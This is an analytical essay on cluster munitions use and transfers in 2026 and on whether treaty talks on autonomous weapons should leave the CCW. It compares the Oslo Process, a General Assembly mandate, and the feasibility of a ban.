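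A Thai military spokesperson publicly confirmed that Thailand had used cluster munitions in its border conflict with Cambodia. Heng Ratana, who heads Cambodia's mine clearance agency, puts the number of submunitions at 6 to 7 million, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). That would exceed the highest figure for Lebanon in 2006. He speaks for one side of the conflict, so the number needs independent confirmation, but Thailand's admission alone counts against the stigmatization claim. The conflict was far smaller than the war in Ukraine, and the political consequences still did not deter Thailand.

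Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel in 2026. *Cluster Munition Monitor* could not verify reports that Israel or the United States had also used them in Iran, or that Israel had used them in Lebanon. If the United States did use them, its record of restraint since 2009 has ended.

The survey lists 18 countries as producers, including some that have not ruled out production. It found evidence of new production in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Poland and Romania had already refused to join the Oslo Declaration. Japan had also refused, but it later became a party to the convention and finished destroying its stocks in 2015.

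The largest transfer now planned is from Turkey to Ukraine. On 3 August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress that Turkey wanted to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from its old stocks. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 70 missiles, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells. The missiles alone contain 66,500 submunitions. Turkey needs American permission for the transfer, and the administration said it was prepared to give it. bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026) notes that Turkey had previously declared that it would not transfer cluster munitions.

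Congress did not formally object within the 15 days it had, according to IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, although Turkey and Ukraine were still negotiating later in August. The plan also involves a company from Bulgaria, which is a party to the convention. If the deal goes ahead through that company, the Bulgarian government will have to explain how this fits with its duty not to assist a transfer.

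### The Vientiane conference

The parties held the Convention's Third Review Conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed on a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) welcomes for its stronger environmental commitments. Laos was an apt host because it is still the country most affected by cluster munitions, half a century after the American bombing ended. Before the conference, cuts to US aid had closed the country's main long-term project for helping survivors.

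According to Heng Ratana, the conference strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions by any party under any circumstances. His wording closely follows the draft the conference's presidency circulated in July, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). In that draft, the parties also "deeply regret" the first withdrawal, promise to work to prevent others and pledge to "foster the stigma" against the weapon. They acknowledge that states have joined more slowly than expected. The draft condemns use by "any actor" but does not name Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand or the United States.

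## Should autonomous weapons talks leave the CCW as cluster munitions did?

Two months after the Vientiane conference, the parties to the CCW held their own review conference in Geneva. The main dispute, over autonomous weapons, ended before dawn on 21 November 2026. The parties told their experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts have until 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

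The experts' mandates have slowly become more concrete. In 2021 the parties asked them to elaborate "possible measures", as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* records. In 2023 the task became "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The task is now the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But all three mandates require consensus, and none commits the parties to a binding treaty. The CCW's 2007 mandate on cluster munitions, to "negotiate a proposal", sounded stronger than "elaborate", but those talks collapsed four years later.

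### What governments wanted

Governments went to Geneva with very different timetables in mind.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Group of seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Decision of 21 November | Two years | An instrument that may or may not bind |

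A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, so the first two proposals both aimed at a treaty. The group of seven consisted of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) notes that they did not propose any specific prohibitions, only that negotiators build on what the experts had agreed in September. Four of the seven (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had belonged to the core group that ran the Oslo Process, but this time they asked to negotiate inside the CCW.

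Peru had also been in the Oslo core group. But Schialer made his proposal as the designated chair of one of the conference's main committees, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). He was therefore probably seeking a compromise more than stating Peru's own wishes.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Later Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of binding rules but attributes the weakened outcome mainly to Russia.

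The main European states are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a treaty. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European governments suggested banning weapons that entirely lack human control and regulating the rest. Britain opposed a binding protocol in 2021 and the next year proposed a manual on how existing law applies.

At the conference's halfway point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. News reports give similar figures, from "nearly 100" to "more than 100". Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. That was slightly fewer than the 166 that backed a resolution in the full Assembly in December 2024, when 3 voted against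 and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch 2024). The campaign's count is a better guide than either vote to how many states might negotiate a treaty, because a vote in New York commits a government to little, as Thailand's vote for the cluster munitions resolution showed.

### The case for leaving

Within hours of the decision, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). In it the group's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Human Rights Watch had made the same recommendation in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Bonnie Docherty wrote with students from her law clinic at Harvard. She condensed the argument in an article for Just Security (2023), published on the fifteenth anniversary of the cluster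 munitions ban's adoption.

Docherty finds four faults in the CCW: its parties do not share a purpose, any one of them can block a decision, they set no deadline, and some try to shut out campaigners. In the Oslo Process, by contrast, states had to make a pledge to join, decisions could be put to a vote, the talks had a fixed end date, and survivors attended.

Docherty cites several disputes at the CCW. At a five-day meeting in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, claiming that sanctions prevented its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two days, and the other three were spent in closed informal talks. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaigners from commenting on the draft report. Most states wanted 20 days of meetings in 2023, but Russia and a few others held out against this. In May 2023, after negotiating past midnight, the experts agreed on a point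 Docherty calls "true but rather obvious", that states must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used" in compliance with the laws of war.

She also argues that consensus does not protect all states equally. Every state has a veto, but a major power can use it without much thought, while a small state that did so would risk alienating an ally it depends on.

The events of November 2026, including the quarrel over the agenda, fit this diagnosis well. But the CCW has produced more than Docherty expected. In September the experts agreed on a set of elements, and Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, counts more than 70 states that accept the group's work as a basis for negotiations. A year earlier, 42 had said so. Supporters who left now could take the agreed elements with them, whereas the Oslo organisers had no comparable text in early 2007.

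Docherty's 2023 article cited NATO states' rejection of Ukraine's requests for cluster munitions as a sign of the ban's influence. That part of her case weakened within weeks of publication, when President Biden agreed in July to send Ukraine the weapons.

Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition campaigning for a treaty, has been less definite about where to negotiate. Before the 2026 conference, it wanted states to start negotiating at once "with all those who are willing to do so". It had also asked for a General Assembly resolution setting the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

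Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist who studies such campaigns, notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after a single failed review conference. In 1996 the first review conference adopted weak rules on landmines, and by October Canada had invited governments to sign a ban the following year. In 2006 Norway announced its own conference on cluster munitions the day the third review conference closed. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have now been through two such failures, in 2021 and 2026. They may have stayed partly because they believe the powers that would stay out of a separate treaty matter more this time. They have also stayed because they lack a host. The News International reports that observers and former military officials want states to consider an outside process, but it names no government that has offered to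 organise one.

### An independent process or a General Assembly mandate

States that leave the CCW have two models. One is an independent process, like those for landmines and cluster munitions, in which the organisers write the draft, set the dates and decide what participants must accept to get in. In the 14-month Ottawa Process on landmines, the organisers asked states for such a commitment twice, before they could attend the opening conference and again before they could take full part in the final negotiations. Campaigners had almost the same standing as governments in both processes, and one American negotiator complained that the landmine talks were "a free for all".

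The other model is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated under a General Assembly mandate. In 2015, 138 states voted to set up a working group, and in 2016, 123 voted to call a negotiating conference. The conference met for a week in March 2017 and three more in June and July, then adopted the treaty. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and one state abstained. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the Dutch vote alone would have blocked the treaty.

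A General Assembly mandate has some clear advantages. The invitation goes to every UN member, including those outside the CCW, and no single government has to pay for or host a series of conferences. A resolution would probably pass, too. It needs at most two-thirds of the states that vote yes or no, so 98 votes in favor would be enough unless more than 49 states voted against. Austria, which led the earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons, could sponsor this one.

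One disadvantage of a UN conference is that it is normally open to members that oppose its goal, so the organisers cannot require a pledge for admission as Norway and New Zealand did. Opponents of the nuclear ban stayed away, but Russia might prefer to attend and argue about procedure, as it has in Geneva. Deciding by vote would limit its ability to obstruct the talks. The nuclear conference also excluded campaigners and the Red Cross from the closed meetings that settled the final text, and Docherty considers this a serious flaw.

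She describes the absence of the nuclear powers as helpful because nobody was there to resist ambitious provisions. Their absence did help the text, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it has not bound anyone who has the weapon. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty would need a better result, whichever route they chose.

### Doubts about leaving

Some governments that want a treaty hesitate to leave the CCW. In 2022 several told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared appearing to sabotage a forum in which they had asked for progress. The group replied that the goal matters more than the forum, and that one process does not prevent another. The Oslo Process did run alongside CCW talks in 2008. Human Rights Watch also pointed to principles from 2019 in which the parties called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which implies there can be others.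 Still, the worry is stronger now, because the same governments have just accepted a two-year mandate and opponents would accuse them of abandoning it.

Other governments question the standing of a treaty made outside the UN, but this objection is fairly easy to answer. The Mine Ban Treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 parties in 2022, while the CCW had 126. The UN secretary-general is also the depositary for the mine and cluster munition treaties, meaning he keeps the official texts and records who joins or leaves.

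A stronger objection to leaving the CCW is that rules on autonomous weapons are worth little without the states that develop them. Human Rights Watch replies that more than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. These figures don't show how many weapons each country held. In the mid-2000s the United States reported stocks of about 728 million submunitions, four times as many as all the parties to the ban have since destroyed. Human Rights Watch also argues that a strong treaty would stigmatize autonomous weapons for everyone. The evidence for this is the cluster munitions ban's effect on states outside it, which has been mixed.

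Some states also fear that a process led by humanitarian concerns would neglect their security. Docherty answers that security is a reason for a treaty, because autonomous weapons could set off an arms race and spread to armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that such weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals. Both are reasons to have rules, but neither helps a government that would be bound by a treaty when its neighbour was not. Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban because of this problem.

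Verification would also be difficult, because a government could change its drones' software as soon as inspectors left. Supporters can fairly reply that the Convention on Cluster Munitions has no standing inspectorate either, and its parties have complied almost completely. But outsiders can usually detect a violation of that treaty because bomblets leave recognisable remnants, whereas the wreck of a drone that chose its own target may look just like that of one a soldier steered.

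### Military value and feasibility

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offer a general way to judge such proposals in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They reviewed successful and failed attempts to control weapons and concluded that the outcome depends on whether control is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's perceived military value relative to its perceived horribleness, which may come from cruel injuries, indiscriminate harm or a threat to stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree clearly on what to give up, whether they can comply and check on each other, and how many must take part for the agreement to work.

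By these standards the cluster munitions ban is a partial success. The evidence from Lebanon made it hard to deny that the weapon was horrible, and Article 2 clearly defined what was banned. But states disagreed about the weapon's military value. Britain could give up its stocks because its generals no longer thought them essential, while the United States, Russia and later Ukraine still saw a use for theirs. The ban could do some good even without those three countries, since every party that destroyed its stocks removed weapons that might have harmed civilians.

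Autonomous weapons are worse candidates for this approach than cluster munitions were on almost every count. Their military value is high and probably rising, partly because a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Governments do not agree that the weapons are horrible. Russia, India and the United States have argued in the CCW that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines do not "panic", and Cuba replied that panic might sometimes be a good thing. The line between permitted and forbidden systems is unclear, and if a few states refuse to join a treaty, many others could be afraid to join.

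Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states may be able to agree on specific cases. One such case is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Scharre discussed in *Army of None* (2018) and again in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. Armies have strong reasons to automate attacks on missiles or vehicles, where speed decides the outcome, and had weaker reasons to automate attacks on individuals. The Red Cross wants the same ban on ethical grounds. But the war in Ukraine has weakened the military argument for it, because both armies now use small drones to hunt individual soldiers every day and would gain from drones that could do so despite jamming.

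Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, doubt the strategy of the campaign against autonomous weapons more than its aim. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they argue that it copies the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers too closely. Landmines had maimed thousands of people whom campaigners could photograph and bring to conferences. Lasers had not, but they were a distinct device that few armies wanted. Autonomy is a function that almost any weapon can have, and it had no comparable victims. Rosert and Sauer recommend that the campaign change its forum, its arguments and the design of the rules it seeks, with more weight on a duty to keep humans in control. Their comparison does not cover cluster munitions, but the contrast with landmines applies to those weapons too, with little change.

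The strategy has since moved in their direction, and the two-tier approach includes such a duty. The question of victims is less settled than in 2021. Tegmark states that autonomous weapons are already killing civilians. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a more cautious account from activists, who say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few cases, but not widely. NPR, citing the UN, reports that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but it describes the drones in that war as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control. Campaigners can therefore firmly trace few of the many drone deaths to a machine's own choice of target.

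CNA, an American research organisation unrelated to CNAS, found that the United States, Russia and China tend to join weapons treaties together or refuse together. All three belong to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but none has joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The pattern covers only a few treaties and does not show that one power's refusal causes another's, but it suggests that a treaty is unlikely to win over just one of them. China might be the exception. It has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using some fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little.

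### The conditions then and now

Several conditions that helped Norway and its partners are missing or incomplete for autonomous weapons.

| Condition | Cluster munitions, 2006–2008 | Autonomous weapons, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented victims | Yes. Clearance teams had counted casualties in Lebanon, and survivors addressed the conferences. | Partly. Drones kill many civilians, but few cases clearly involve a machine choosing the target. |
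| A bounded object | Yes. Negotiators could count and weigh submunitions. | No. Autonomy depends on software, and the agreed description is only a working one. |
| Stockpilers willing to disarm | Some. Britain, France and Germany gave up their stocks. | Little sign so far. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. |
| A lead state | Yes. Norway launched the process and a core group ran it. | Partly. Seven states sponsored treaty talks, but inside the CCW. |
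| A deadline | Yes. Participants promised a treaty by the end of 2008. | Partly. The experts have until 2028, but need not produce a binding text. |
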